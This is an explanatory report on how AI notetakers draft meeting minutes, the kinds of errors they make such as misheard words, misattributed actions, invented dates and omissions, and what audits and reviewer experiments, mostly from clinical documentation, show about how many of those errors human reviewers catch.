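# Human review of AI-generated meeting minutes before release

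## How AI-drafted minutes are made and what the review step must catch

Minutes are a written record of what the participants in a meeting decided, who is to do what, and usually some of the reasons. Committees, company boards and councils keep them so that absent members can catch up, staff can carry out decisions, and people can consult them in a later dispute. Many organisations now use software to write the first draft. Bussewitz (2026), in *AI notetakers promise easy meeting recaps, but some professionals question their use*, describes an AI notetaker as an application or device that records a conversation, transcribes it and summarises it with a large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. The recap and to-do list can arrive seconds after an hour-long video call.

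A person should then correct the text. *Effective Board Minutes and the Use of AI* (2025), a joint statement by two Australian professional bodies, AICD and the Governance Institute of Australia, recommends that the company secretary's office, the chief executive, the chair and the board all review it critically. *AutoMeet* (Baeuerle, Radyschevski and Pado, 2025), which describes a pilot at the engineering company Bosch, gives the job to whoever convened the meeting. The draft minutes are the model's uncorrected text, and the review step is the reading and correcting of that text. Release is when the minutes are sent to readers, published or filed as the record.

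### From the microphone to the draft

Take an invented meeting. The buildings committee of a small museum sits round a table with a recorder running. Tom, the caretaker, reports that the north wall needs repointing, which means fresh mortar between the bricks. Before Tom has quite finished, Priya, the treasurer, says "I'll get the quotes". Ruth, in the chair, wants the work done before winter and proposes a budget of £14,000. Daniel remarks that nobody has looked at the roof yet, and votes against when Ruth calls for a show of hands. Anna, the secretary, takes notes. A minute after the meeting the software delivers this:

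> The north wall needs repainting before winter. Tom will obtain quotes by 31 October. The committee approved a budget of £14,000.

It reads well, and it has four errors in it.

The audio recording missed Daniel's raised hand, which made no sound. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (Kuhn, 2026), a review of the software that drafts doctors' notes, lists similar losses, including gestures, side conversations and unspoken reasoning. Each later stage works from the output of the previous one, so even a good summary cannot recover what the recording missed.

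Speech recognition then turns the sound into a transcript. The system identifies likely speech sounds and picks the most probable words to fit them, so many of its mistakes are real words in plausible sentences. It may write "repainting" for "repointing", for example, because the two sound similar and "repainting" is much more common. For *A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors*, Harrington, Wormald and Buckley (2026) took five-minute extracts from thirteen young British men with regional accents. They ran these through a variant of Whisper, OpenAI's open-source recogniser, and compared the output with a transcript they had corrected by hand. Errors made up around 10% of the transcripts, and more than half were substitutions of one word or phrase for another. Of these substitutions, 26.5% made sense on the page, sounded like what the speaker had said, and changed the meaning, as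 when "I did look at that" became "I didn't look at that".

The transcripts also had gaps. One gap covered eleven seconds of speech, about fifty words. Where the software could not transcribe an unintelligible passage, it left no mark to show that anyone had spoken. The recordings were of single speakers with good microphones in a quiet room. Software would probably transcribe a committee talking across a table less accurately, although the men in these recordings had accents that such systems handle less well than standard English.

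Another step, diarization, assigns each stretch of speech to a speaker. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing*, a paper on voice input at work, puts the error rate of even leading systems at 10–20% for spontaneous, overlapping talk.

*The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) points out that to check a speaker label, someone has to find the moment in the audio and listen to the voice. Short remarks are especially likely to be mislabelled. *Interactive In-Meeting Speaker Correction with Human Feedback* (2025) describes how software can merge a few words from one person into a longer turn by another, so that the whole segment carries one name. Priya's four words become part of Tom's report, and the minutes list getting quotes as Tom's job.

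The language model writes the minutes from this transcript and from instructions about length and layout. It builds the text by repeatedly adding a likely continuation, and in minutes a date often follows an action. At the museum, "before winter" became 31 October, although nobody had given a date. *DIAL-SUMMER* (2026), a catalogue of errors in summaries of dialogue, has separate categories for things a speaker never said and for explanations brought in from outside the conversation. Models can also get names wrong. *OSynth* (Porada, Tripathi and colleagues, 2026) ran synthetic meetings through two sets of current models. In one case, the OpenAI set assigned an action to "Bevan", a person who did not exist, when it had only the audio. When it also had its own notes of earlier meetings, it wrote "Devin". It named the right person, Devon Ashby, only when it was also given staff names, emails,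 slides and voice samples. Across the test meetings, its score for assigning actions correctly rose from 0.485 with audio alone to 0.690 with all the extra material.

Summarising also means leaving things out. Daniel's remark about the roof was one sentence in a long discussion, and the decision went the other way. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) tested 18 language models on 3,000 written opinions about public questions and found that their summaries under-represented minority positions. The study did not test committee talk, but a lone objector in a meeting is in much the same position.

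Transcript errors can change form when a language model drafts the minutes, and the model corrects some of them. *Recent Trends in Distant Conversational Speech Recognition* (2025), a review of two competitions in transcribing conversations, notes that summarising can compensate for some wrong words and speaker labels. If Tom had also talked about mortar, the draft might have recovered "repointing". The model may also write something vaguer, so a misheard sentence can reach the reviewer as an omission. *SAUCE* (2026) follows one Spanish conversation through machine transcription and translation. The resulting summary said that a man had shown a lack of interest, when in fact he had not received assistance. Other parts of the summary became generic and lost the connections between facts.

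### What the reviewer can compare the draft with

Anna may have the recording, the transcript, her own notes and her memory. They are not equally useful for each of the four errors.

| Error in the draft | Recording | Transcript | Anna's notes | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Repainting" for "repointing" | Settles it | Has the same wrong word | Settle it if she wrote the term down | Helps if she knows the wall |
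| Quotes assigned to Tom | Settles it, by voice | Has the same wrong label | Settle it if she put a name to the action | Priya is likely to notice |
| "By 31 October" | Contains no date | Contains no date | Contain no date | Weak, since the date is plausible |
| Daniel's vote missing | Has the remark, not the hand | Has the remark, not the hand | Settle it if she noted the vote | Daniel will know |

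The transcript is the quickest source to search, but it doesn't help catch errors that began in it. The recording is better evidence but slow to use, and a reviewer who reads the transcript while listening is influenced by it. Harrington and colleagues cite experiments in which seeing an existing transcript changed what listeners heard. They had this problem themselves when correcting their own reference transcript, missing several errors in the early rounds despite their phonetic training.

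Some reviewers will have less material than Anna to check the draft against. ai@cam's *How AI is helping reduce the burden of committee administration* (2026) describes a trial in which the University of Cambridge restricts access to recordings and deletes them once the notes are final. This protects confidential business, but nobody can go back to the audio afterwards. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia recommend that the company secretary keep taking notes even when software transcribes the meeting.

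Reading the draft alone is a weak check. Kirstein, Ruas and Gipp (2024), in *What's Wrong?*, sorted the errors in meeting summaries into nine types and marked which ones a checker can find only with the transcript. Repetition, incoherence and poor language are visible in the draft itself. The six types that require the transcript are total omission, partial omission, confused references (including statements credited to the wrong person), invented or distorted content, wrong order, and irrelevant material.

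Most of the errors that matter in review are false statements or omissions. A false statement is anything in the draft that the meeting does not support, including wrong figures and wrong speakers. An omission is something important that the participants said or decided but the draft leaves out. Anna can notice a false statement such as "31 October" while reading the draft and check where it came from. She can't find the omission of Daniel's vote that way, because nothing in the draft points to it. She has to go through her notes or the transcript and check whether each item is in the draft and whether it should be.

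Checking for omissions takes far more reading. In the collection that Kirstein and colleagues assembled, the average meeting was about 9,070 words long and the average machine summary about 117. Finding omissions also takes judgement, because minutes are supposed to leave most things out. The Australian statement advises against reporting who said what in a board discussion, but it advises recording any vote against a resolution. By that standard, the minutes should include Daniel's vote, whether or not they include the remark about the roof.

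Leaving out a fact can do as much damage as inventing one. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026), a study of discussions among AI agents, gives the example of a supplier that had passed every electrical safety inspection but took nine days to answer urgent repair calls. A summary that mentions the inspections but omits the nine-day response time can change the decision "without introducing any false claim".

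### Approval at the next meeting

In many bodies, the members provide a second check on the minutes. UNC School of Government's *What is the process for the review and approval of minutes* describes how this works in local government. The clerk prepares the draft, the members read it and propose changes, and the board votes on those changes and approves the result. *Generative AI tools in the boardroom?* (2026), guidance from the law firm Clifford Chance, advises companies to do the same at the next board meeting, after reviewing the draft for inaccuracies, omissions, misattributions and lost context.

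Approval brings in people who were not part of the first review, including Daniel. It also matters legally because, in Australia, signed minutes are evidence of what happened unless someone proves otherwise. The AICD and Governance Institute of Australia warn that a court may doubt whether a board considered an issue missing from its minutes.

However, members may make this check weeks after the meeting, largely from memory, and the minutes may already have been released. Hadnall Parish Council's *Minutes 2026*, a page from an English village council, gives the public draft minutes that can be altered until the next meeting approves them. Some notetakers email a summary to everyone as soon as the call ends, before anyone has reviewed it, which is why the Australian statement advises limiting or disabling automatic distribution. By the time the museum's committee meets again, Tom may already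 have acted on the minutes and collected three quotes for paint.

Clifford Chance recommends that companies approve the minutes first and then delete the AI transcripts and summaries, unless they have a legal duty to keep them. If an organisation deletes its recordings before approval, members have only notes and memory to settle a disagreement.

### Counting the errors that remain

Suppose a draft contains *e* errors. The detection rate, *d*, is the share of them that the reviewer finds, and *i* is the number of new errors that the reviewer adds. If the reviewer correctly fixes everything found, the residual errors, those still in the document at release, number

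*e*(1 − *d*) + *i*.

Suppose Anna strikes out the invented date and gives the quotes back to Priya, but misses "repainting" and the omitted vote. She also remembers an earlier figure and changes the budget from the correct £14,000 to £12,000. Then *e* is 4, *d* is 0.5 and *i* is 1, so three errors remain. Leaving "repainting" alone is undercorrection, and changing the budget is overcorrection. Review reduces the number of errors only when *ed*, the number found and fixed, is larger than *i*.

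A reviewer who catches most errors can still leave at least one in most documents. Suppose each draft has four errors, again an invented figure, and the reviewer catches each with probability 0.8, independently of the others, and adds none. The reviewer would catch all four in 0.8⁴, or about 41%, of documents, and at least one error would remain in the other 59%. For 95% of such documents to be free of errors after review, the reviewer would need to catch each error with a probability of about 98.7%.

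Independence is a strong assumption. A reviewer who catches every error in four of every five drafts and approves the fifth unread also has a detection rate of 0.8, but leaves errors in only 20% of documents, with all four errors remaining in each. A single *d* can hide differences between kinds of error. If each draft has two false statements and two omissions, a reviewer who finds 90% of the false statements and 30% of the omissions has an overall rate of 0.6 and leaves an average of 1.6 errors per document, 1.4 of them omissions. The formula also gives every error the same weight, so a wrong deadline counts as much as an omitted vote.

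### Why clinical notes are the closest comparison

Few studies have measured these quantities for minutes. The closest well-studied equivalent is the clinical note drafted by an ambient scribe, software that records a medical consultation and writes the note from the recording. The production steps are the same, and the reviewer, like Anna, was in the room. The errors Kuhn describes would also be familiar at the museum. For example, the draft records a clinician's question as something the patient reported, or lists a symptom the patient denied as present. In one simulated test of five products, omissions made up about three-quarters of the errors.

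Most of the differences between reviewing a clinical note and reviewing minutes favour the clinician. A clinical note has one author, who led the conversation and is largely recording their own findings and reasoning, while a secretary records other people's business, sometimes on an unfamiliar subject. Clinicians are professionally responsible for the notes they sign, whereas a secretary, a chair and a committee share responsibility for minutes. A consultation usually has only two or three speakers, so there are fewer chances to credit a remark to the wrong one. The note also follows a fixed format, so a reviewer is likely to notice an empty space under "medication". An agenda helps reviewers find gaps in minutes in the same way, but it has no heading for an objection like Daniel's, so it would not show that the objection was missing.

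If clinicians miss many errors, minute-takers probably do too, and a good result from a clinic is weaker evidence that review of minutes works. However, minute-takers may have more time for review. A clinician often has another patient waiting, whereas one Cambridge administrator told ai@cam that writing up a single council meeting can take a whole day. Minutes also go back to the people who attended the meeting, a check that a signed clinical note does not ordinarily get.

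## Audits of how often AI drafts are wrong

The number of errors in a draft, *e* in the formula above, determines the reviewer's workload. Researchers estimate this number by comparing uncorrected drafts with the recording or transcript and counting the discrepancies. Several teams have done this for meeting summaries, and more have done it for clinical notes. They found errors in anywhere from 6% of documents to nearly all of them, and much of that variation comes from differences in how they counted.

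### Meeting summaries from older models

Kirstein and colleagues sorted summary errors into nine types. For their QMSum Mistake dataset, six annotators checked 200 machine-written summaries of staged business meetings, academic meetings and parliamentary sessions for these errors. The annotators marked errors in 169 of the summaries. Their agreement was good, averaging 0.78 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance.

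| Error type | What the annotators marked | Count |
|---|---|---|
| Total omission | An important topic is missing | 161 |
| Redundancy | The summary repeats itself | 160 |
| Partial omission | A topic appears without its important detail | 159 |
| Coreference | A statement or reference points to the wrong person or thing | 153 |
| Language | Wording is wrong, ungrammatical or ambiguous | 150 |
| Incoherence | Sentences do not follow from each other | 148 |
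| Structure | Events are in the wrong order | 145 |
| Hallucination | Content is invented or distorted | 143 |
| Irrelevance | Unrelated or minor material is included | 137 |

The yes-or-no labels suggest that each count is a number of summaries. If so, the average faulty summary had eight of the nine error types, and at least 135 summaries must have had both a total omission and invented or distorted content.

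These figures are not an error rate for software in use today. The summaries came from two early language models, GPT-3.5 and Phi-3 mini, and from three systems of an older design. Kirstein and colleagues wanted examples for testing automatic correction, so they picked the older systems for their severe mistakes and the language models for their subtle ones. They included the 31 clean summaries as controls, so the proportion with errors, 85%, reflects how they built the collection. They also capped each summary at 200 tokens, or roughly 150 words, which is too short to cover a 9,000-word meeting, so some omissions were unavoidable.

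### Meeting summaries from newer models

In *Evaluating AI Meeting Summaries with a Reusable Cross-Domain Pipeline*, Zhong, Wang and Zhang (2026) tested GPT-4.1-mini, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.1 for the software company Cisco, using 34 city council meetings, 22 private company meetings and 58 White House press briefings. Two language models wrote a reference list of the points and decisions in each meeting, and people corrected the lists for the company meetings. The same two models then judged the summaries against the lists.

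The judges accepted about 70% of the claims about council and company meetings, whichever model wrote the summary, and 42% to 47% of those about press briefings. The models differed more in how much they left out. Across all the meetings, GPT-4.1-mini covered 80% of the items on the reference lists and GPT-5.1 covered 94%.

For a council meeting, the list averaged about 30 items, and a summary made about as many claims. On those averages, a reviewer would get a summary with nine or ten claims that the judges rejected, whichever model wrote it. The summary would also omit about seven of the listed items with GPT-4.1-mini and about three with GPT-5.1.

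The true number of errors in a summary is probably lower than ten, because the judges checked claims against the reference list and could count a true remark as an error if the list omitted it. The press briefings fit this explanation, since their summaries made 1.41 claims per listed item, compared with just over one elsewhere, and more of those claims failed.

AI judges can also be too lenient. In *Token Distribution versus Data Volume*, Sood, Gardiner and Condell (2026) had two people recheck 741 decisions that an AI judge had made about facts in machine-written minutes. Where the two people agreed with each other but not with the judge, the judge had been too lenient in 87% to 94% of cases. Sood and colleagues advise treating the judge's scores as upper bounds.

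Human checks of this kind are scarce, partly because they cost money. AutoMin is a recurring competition in writing minutes automatically, and in 2023 its organisers had people score the entries. Shinde, Besacier and colleagues (2025) report in *Findings of the Third Automatic Minuting (AutoMin) Challenge* that the organisers had no funds for this in 2025, and that only one team entered the minuting task. The organisers used GPT-4 to score minutes instead and compared its scores with the human ones from 2023. The correlation was 0.17 for adequacy, meaning coverage of the main topics, and 0.13 for relevance. An old measure that counts words shared with a human-written version correlated better with the human scores, at about 0.3. GPT scorers also tended to favour minutes written by GPT models.

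GPT-4 could recognise minutes that were completely wrong. The organisers found that 45 sets of minutes in their data belonged to other meetings, and GPT-4 gave these much lower scores for adequacy and relevance. It had more difficulty ranking plausible minutes by quality, and Shinde and colleagues call for a new round of human assessment.

Newer models also make errors that are easy to miss. *Evaluation-as-Search* (Khairy, Hosseinkashi and colleagues, 2026) tested AI answers to questions about meetings, which, like minutes, draw on transcripts. GPT-5.2-chat failed on 5.2% of the questions and GPT-4.1-mini on 15.3%, as judged by another AI model. More than 60% of the failures were paraphrases that overstated someone's certainty, quantities that the transcript did not justify, or statements credited to the wrong speaker. An unjustified quantity might be "most members" when two people had spoken.

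Khairy and colleagues deliberately used hard questions. Their software learned where a model was weak and tested it with more questions of that kind. In a direct comparison, this search found failures on 7.1% of questions, compared with 2.9% for random questioning.

Scoring rules can have an even larger effect. In Porada and colleagues' synthetic meetings, Google's system scored 0.069 for assigning actions from audio alone, while OpenAI's scored 0.485. But OpenAI's system got partial credit for part of a name, while Google's had to match the whole name exactly. Google's transcripts recovered more of the numbers and dates from audio alone, 96% against 68% for OpenAI's, which contained errors such as "PAX eight" for "pacs.008", a code for a type of payment message. Porada and colleagues do not expect their figures to hold for real recordings.

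### A census of clinical notes

The largest recent count comes from medicine. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same 142 consultations through three commercial ambient scribes and examined all 565 resulting notes. Of these consultations, 57 were British recordings with actors as patients, 45 were American, and the researchers wrote the other 40.

A language model first checked every note twelve times, eleven times for one particular kind of error and once for anything else. It proposed 13,678 candidate errors and rated 5,898 important enough to pursue. Two models from different companies then compared each of these with the note and the transcript, with instructions to reject any candidate they could justify rejecting. A third model settled disagreements. The panel upheld 618 of the 5,898 candidates (10.48%). These were in 177 notes, so 31.3% of the notes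 had at least one verified error.

A physician on the research team checked 21 of the upheld errors without knowing the panel's verdicts and agreed with 20. A clinician from outside the team agreed with all 12 in another sample. The 618 findings include repeats because different passes could report the same mistake. Fox and colleagues estimate that there were about 265 separate errors.

The products had no access to patient records and often invented a missing name, sex or date. Excluding invented identities and dates lowers the share of notes with a failure to 24.8%. A meeting tool that has the invitation list would also be less likely to guess at names.

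Other errors in the census have close equivalents in minutes. One note recorded a heart trace as done when the clinic had not yet booked it. Another recorded a choice between two antibiotics as two prescriptions. In one consultation, the clinician suggested a thumb splint and immediately withdrew the idea, but the note listed the splint as applied. In minutes, the same mistake would record a dropped suggestion as a committee decision.

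### How many of the errors are omissions

In the census, omissions were 23.1% of the verified errors. Fox and colleagues set out figures from earlier audits, in which people judged the notes and omissions made up a much larger share of the errors. Biro and colleagues (2025) found that the share was 54% in one product and 83% in another. Anderson and colleagues (2025), who ran the simulated test of five products mentioned earlier, found 76.3%. Kernberg and colleagues (2024) found 86.3% in notes that ChatGPT-4 wrote from transcripts.

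Part of the gap comes from the census panel, which upheld 24.6% of candidate inventions but only 6.1% of candidate omissions. Invented content is fairly easy to confirm by checking the transcript. To confirm an omission, the panel has to decide that the missing fact belonged in the note, and a panel told to reject candidates can usually find a reason it did not. The panel also rejected an omission if the fact appeared anywhere else in the note, even under a heading where readers wouldn't look for it. This accounted for a quarter of the rejections in a sample of 40.

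The share of errors that are omissions is also a poor guide to how often notes leave something out. If a product invents very little, most of its errors will be omissions even when it leaves out few facts. Counting the notes with omissions avoids this problem, and the disagreement nearly disappears. In Taylor and colleagues (2026), physicians assessed 356 of their own AI-drafted notes and reported accidental omissions in 18%. The census found verified omissions in 15.4% of notes.

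Deciding what belonged in the document is even harder for minutes. Two careful auditors could agree on every word spoken at the museum and still disagree about whether the draft should have included Daniel's remark about the roof.

### How the method changes the count

An early version of the census panel upheld 37.3% of the candidates it reviewed, compared with 10.48% for the final version. The difference can't be attributed to one cause, because the early panel used three older-generation models from a single family and worked on a smaller set of notes.

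Fox and colleagues therefore tested the effect of the instruction alone. They had the stricter of their two main models review 115 of the notes again, with 1,295 candidate errors, using the same evidence and settings. The model had first been told to reject any candidate error it could justify rejecting, and was now told to keep any that a reasonable reviewer would want corrected, however minor.

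| Review of the same 1,295 candidates | Candidates upheld | Notes with an upheld error |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter model, strict instruction | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| More lenient model, strict instruction | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Full panel, strict instruction | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| Stricter model, lenient instruction | 79.0% | 96.5% |

So the same notes can support a claim that about a quarter have an error or that nearly all do. The lenient review kept everything the panel had upheld and added 889 more candidates, most of them presumably less serious. But the strict count did leave out some real errors. The two clinicians checked 13 candidates that the panel had rated important and then rejected, and they considered all 13 genuine. However, between them they called 45 of the 46 items they saw genuine, and Fox and colleagues point out that clinicians may simply tend to accept an error once someone has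 flagged it.

The measured error rate can also depend on whether a person or a machine checks the drafts. Bergman and colleagues (2026), a vendor's research team whose study Fox and colleagues cite, tested both on AI-drafted notes. Clinicians working unaided found errors in 6.2% of the notes, and an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4%.

The clinicians may have missed three-quarters of the faulty notes, since people reading without help overlook things. But the automated reviewer may instead have flagged wording that no clinician would bother to change, in which case about three-quarters of its flagged notes were false alarms. The true rate could also lie between the two, or outside them if both methods missed the same errors. To find out, someone would have to recheck the disputed notes against the recordings, using an agreed definition of an error.

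It is hard to agree on what counts as an error. Another vendor's team, Vachhani and colleagues (2026), cut the share of flagged notes from 35.2% to 9.1% by treating reasonable clinical inferences as supported. At the museum, a draft might say that the committee considered the wall urgent when nobody used that word, though Ruth did want the work finished before winter. One auditor would call this false and another a fair summary. In a test that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors in documentation were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is chance.

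Human annotators can also be too strict. In *Real-World Summarization* (2025), which did not concern meetings, experts rechecked passages that paid online annotators had marked as errors and found no error in slightly over half. The researchers suspected that annotators had marked a statement as wrong when they could not quickly find it in a long source text. A person checking minutes against a two-hour transcript could easily do the same and change a sentence that was right.

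### The reviewer's task

Under the strict standard of the census, more than two-thirds of drafts have no serious error, so a reviewer would read about two good drafts for each bad one and would have to stay alert through all of them. Under the lenient standard, almost every draft needs some correction. Both findings can be true of the same drafts, so a reviewer may be constantly correcting trivial mistakes and still miss a serious one.

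In the audits, AI drafts attach the wrong names to actions, misstate figures, and confuse proposals with decisions often enough to justify checking each of these details against a source. Automated checkers are a weak substitute for a person searching for omissions, because AI judges are much worse at detecting missing content than added content.

None of these studies shows whether AI drafts are worse than what a person would have written. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) checked 98 clinician-written notes from public research collections against their transcripts and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The standard was demanding, and most secretaries' minutes would probably fail it too. A vendor's comparison cited in the paper reported invented content in 31% of AI-drafted notes and 20% of notes physicians wrote themselves.

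These audits examined material quite different from formal minutes. The meeting studies mostly scored general summaries, and the clinical ones covered consultations. None took draft minutes awaiting a secretary's corrections and counted the errors that would have mattered to the committee, such as a missing vote against a motion. The error rate for minutes could be higher than in the census, because meetings have more speakers and more crosstalk, or lower, because minutes record less detail than a clinical note.

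An organisation could audit its own drafts if it first wrote down what counts as an error, but it would need a fair number of drafts to estimate the error rate precisely. From the 115 notes in the re-review, Fox and colleagues estimated a rate of 27.8%, with a 95% confidence interval from 20.5% to 36.6%. A committee that meets monthly would take almost ten years to produce that many sets of minutes.

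## Experiments that count the errors reviewers find

To measure a detection rate, *d* in the formula above, researchers need a list of the errors in each draft. In a planted-error study, they have this list because they inserted the errors themselves. Otherwise, they have to find the errors by comparing the draft with its source, then check which ones the reviewer dealt with. Fox and colleagues, in their paper on machine judges, collected published detection rates for people, which range from about 25% to 92%. All of these rates come from medicine, and none concerns meeting summaries.

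### Three clinicians with the source beside them

*CARE* (Bedi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment most like Anna checking draft minutes against a transcript. The CARE software marks probable errors in machine-written medical summaries. It puts a red flag on summary sentences that the source may not support, and a blue flag on source sentences that the summary may have wrongly left out.

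Three clinicians each reviewed 25 documents, a mixture of simulated consultations and hospital records. They read the source and the summary, highlighted any important source sentences missing from the summary, and then edited the summary. Documents were shown with or without flags at random, which gave 37 reviews with flags and 38 without. GPT-5 produced the answer key by labelling the source sentences that a good summary would keep and checking whether the summary covered them.

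| Measure | Without flags | With flags |
|---|---|---|
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted | 50.4% | 60.3% |
| The same, for each clinician | 70%, 63%, 20% | 71%, 76%, 33% |
| Omissions the clinicians highlighted or the software flagged | 50.4% | 79.0% |
| False statements the clinicians removed or rewrote | 47% | 56% |
| Minutes per review | 11.4 | 11.3 |

Clinicians working unaided missed half of the omissions (95% confidence interval 41% to 60%), even though they had the whole source and were told to look for gaps.

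The 79.0% includes every omission the software flagged, whether or not the clinician responded. The clinicians' own detection rate rose by 9.9 points, which could be chance given so few reviews (*p* = 0.08). The software flagged 56.7% of the omissions, and the clinicians highlighted another 22.3% that it had missed. By subtraction, the clinicians highlighted only about two-thirds of the omissions that the software had flagged. They may have overlooked the rest, disagreed with the flags, or seen no need to highlight a sentence that was already blue. Bedi and colleagues did not log whether clinicians accepted or rejected each flag.

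The flags made no visible difference to the finished text. When GPT-5 relabelled 70 of the edited summaries, editing had cut the omission rate by about 12 percentage points with or without flags. The rise from 47% to 56% in corrected false statements cannot be attributed to the flags either, because the clinicians edited flagged and unflagged ones at similar rates. One clinician reported rewriting most summaries from scratch, which can remove a false statement without anyone noticing that it was false.

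The 50.4% may overstate how well the clinicians found omissions, because they marked so many sentences. They marked an average of 33 per review, and only 15.2% of those matched the answer key. Their reviewing speed, 8.4 seconds per source sentence, suggests that a typical source had about 80 sentences, so they marked roughly 40% of it. Someone who marked 40% of the sentences at random would find about 40% of the omissions, roughly 10 percentage points fewer than the clinicians found. This is only a rough estimate, because the documents varied a lot in length.

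Some of the unmatched highlights were probably reasonable. GPT-5 judged importance against a single human-written summary, and another summary might have included different facts. Two clinicians who independently labelled a sample of the consultations also disagreed about which omissions mattered. The three reviewers had co-written the paper and worked on test documents with no patient waiting. Fox and colleagues call the result "an optimistic upper bound".

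At a detection rate of 0.5, a reviewer facing four independent errors would find all four in about 6% of documents.

### Errors that researchers planted

Fox and colleagues also describe a study by Biro and colleagues (2025), separate from the audit mentioned earlier, in which physicians reviewed AI-drafted patient messages containing planted errors. The physicians, who did not have the source document, caught between a quarter and a third of the objective errors and about the same share of the omissions. Fox and colleagues do not give the number of physicians or messages, so it is hard to judge how reliable these figures are.

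Radiologists did better on a different task. In *Error Detection in Emergency Radiology Reports Using a Large Language Model*, Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) gave 100 Chinese emergency reports to twelve radiologists: four residents (still in training), four attending radiologists and four senior radiologists. Half of the reports were correct, and the other half contained a total of 64 planted errors. In the paper's main comparison, two residents found 51.6% and 53.1% of the errors, while the more experienced readers found between 68.8% and 93.8%. Fox and colleagues report that the twelve readers found between 42% and 92% of the omissions, with a mean of 61.8%.

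These omissions were easier to find than Daniel's missing vote. In some, a single word was missing, so "no fracture" became "fracture". In others, the radiologist had described an abnormality in the findings but left it out of the conclusion. A careful reader can catch both kinds by comparing parts of the report. The equivalent in minutes would be a decision that appears in the discussion but not in the list of actions.

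Ben Abacha, Yim and colleagues (2024), in *MEDEC*, tested whether doctors could find errors using only their medical knowledge, with no source document. Two doctors read 569 clinical texts, each either correct or containing one planted error, such as a wrong diagnosis or drug. They had to say whether each text contained an error and, if so, identify the sentence and correct it. One doctor judged correctly whether there was an error in 80% of the texts, and the other in 72%. Fox and colleagues quote 0.81 and 0.69, which are the scores on the texts adapted from medical exam questions.

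The two doctors scored 66% and 67% for identifying the sentence with the error or correctly reporting that there was none. These accuracy scores include credit for passing correct texts, so they are not detection rates. In the full test set, 51.3% of the texts contained an error. If the texts the doctors reviewed had the same mix, the first doctor found the planted error in between 33% and 73% of the faulty texts, and the second in between 35% and 91%. The exact figures depend on how many correct texts each doctor wrongly flagged.

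The gap between the first doctor's two scores reflects the roughly 14% of all the texts in which this doctor was right that there was an error but chose the wrong sentence. A reviewer who did that with minutes would change a correct sentence (an overcorrection) and leave the incorrect one (an undercorrection).

### A newsroom with an editor

Wang, Lua and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Human Creativity in the Presence of AI Creativity Tools*, followed a student newsroom for 14 weeks as it turned its own articles into short TikTok videos. Five student journalists used a tool built on GPT-4 to draft scripts, edited the drafts and filmed themselves performing them. They could check the drafts against the original article, and had sometimes reported the story themselves. One researcher acted as editor and reviewed the first version of each of the 26 videos.

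The editor found 15 major problems, each serious enough to require reshooting the whole video, and attributed 11 of them to the AI. Of 19 minor problems, 15 came from the AI. The students had read these lines, edited around them and spoken them on camera. When the researchers asked the students why they had kept awkward phrases such as "a little bird told me", the typical answer was "I guess it seemed OK." Two professional television journalists who tried the tool also accepted poor suggestions.

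We can learn little from these numbers about how often the students caught errors, because nobody counted the problems they fixed before the editor saw the video. The students reported rewriting about half of each AI script. The AI's share is large partly because the students used the tool for 20 of the 26 videos. If a student edited an AI draft and an error remained, the editor attributed it to the AI.

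Only four of the 26 AI problems concerned missing or unclear facts. The most common major problem was a tone so cheerful that the news sounded like an advertisement, and others included excessive length and an abrupt opening. The study is better evidence that a second reader finds problems the first let through than that the students trusted the software too much, a tendency called automation bias.

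The students improved. Every student's first video needed a complete reshoot, but by their sixth, two of the five had produced one that needed no changes. The editor thought they had learned to anticipate, to some extent, what the tool would suggest. She had also been criticizing their work for weeks, so practice alone may not have been enough.

### The fall from 63.6% to 7.8%

The most encouraging result comes from older software. *For the record* (O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues, 2026), a review of AI documentation for dentists, reports that human review reduced clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures appear in a passage on clinicians editing and approving drafts. Both the percentages and the reviewers need some explanation.

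In the original study, *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018) examined 217 notes that 144 physicians at two American health organisations had dictated in 2016. Speech-recognition software transcribed each dictation, a professional transcriptionist corrected the text, and the physician then reviewed and signed it. The researchers made their own transcript of each dictation by playing the audio repeatedly, and compared all three versions with it. Two physicians judged which errors could plausibly change the meaning of the note and affect the patient's care.

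| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Clinically significant errors | All errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software's text | 138 (63.6%) | 468 | 8,161 |
| After the transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 | 461 |
| After the physician signed | 17 (7.8%) | 21 | 328 |

The percentages are therefore shares of notes with at least one such error. The number of errors fell even further, by about 96%. But the transcriptionists removed 427 of the 447 clinically significant errors that disappeared, and few organisations that use AI for minutes have anyone in this role.

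The table shows net changes, since a reviewer can add errors as well as remove them. Zhou and colleagues measured *ed* − *i* in the earlier formula, so the true detection rate must be at least as high as the percentage reduction, provided that the reviewers corrected what they found. The transcriptionists therefore detected at least 91% of clinically significant errors, and the physicians detected at least 49% of those the transcriptionists had missed. The physicians removed a net 29% of the errors of all kinds that remained after the transcriptionists' review.

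Some physicians seem to have barely read the text. When a recording was unintelligible, the transcriptionist left a row of question marks for the physician to fill in. Sixteen signed notes still had the question marks, and in three of those the missing word was clinically significant. Another signed note described a "grown mass" where the physician had dictated "groin mass". In one case, the software dropped the abbreviation for "as needed" from a prescription for oxycodone, an opioid painkiller, and neither the transcriptionist nor the physician restored it.

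The median time between a note's return and the physician's signature was almost a day, and the mean was more than four days. Zhou and colleagues could not tell how much of that time anyone spent reading the notes. They warned that errors might increase if hospitals dropped the transcriptionists and left all the editing to clinicians. A secretary who corrects AI minutes alone is in much the same position as those clinicians.

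### Why the results differ so much

| Study | Reviewers and sample | What they could check against | Source of the answer key | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bedi and colleagues, without flags | 3 clinicians, 38 reviews | Full source | GPT-5's labels | 50.4% of omissions highlighted |
| Patient messages, as reported by Fox and colleagues | Physicians | No source document | Planted errors | About 25–33% of omissions, and the same of objective errors |
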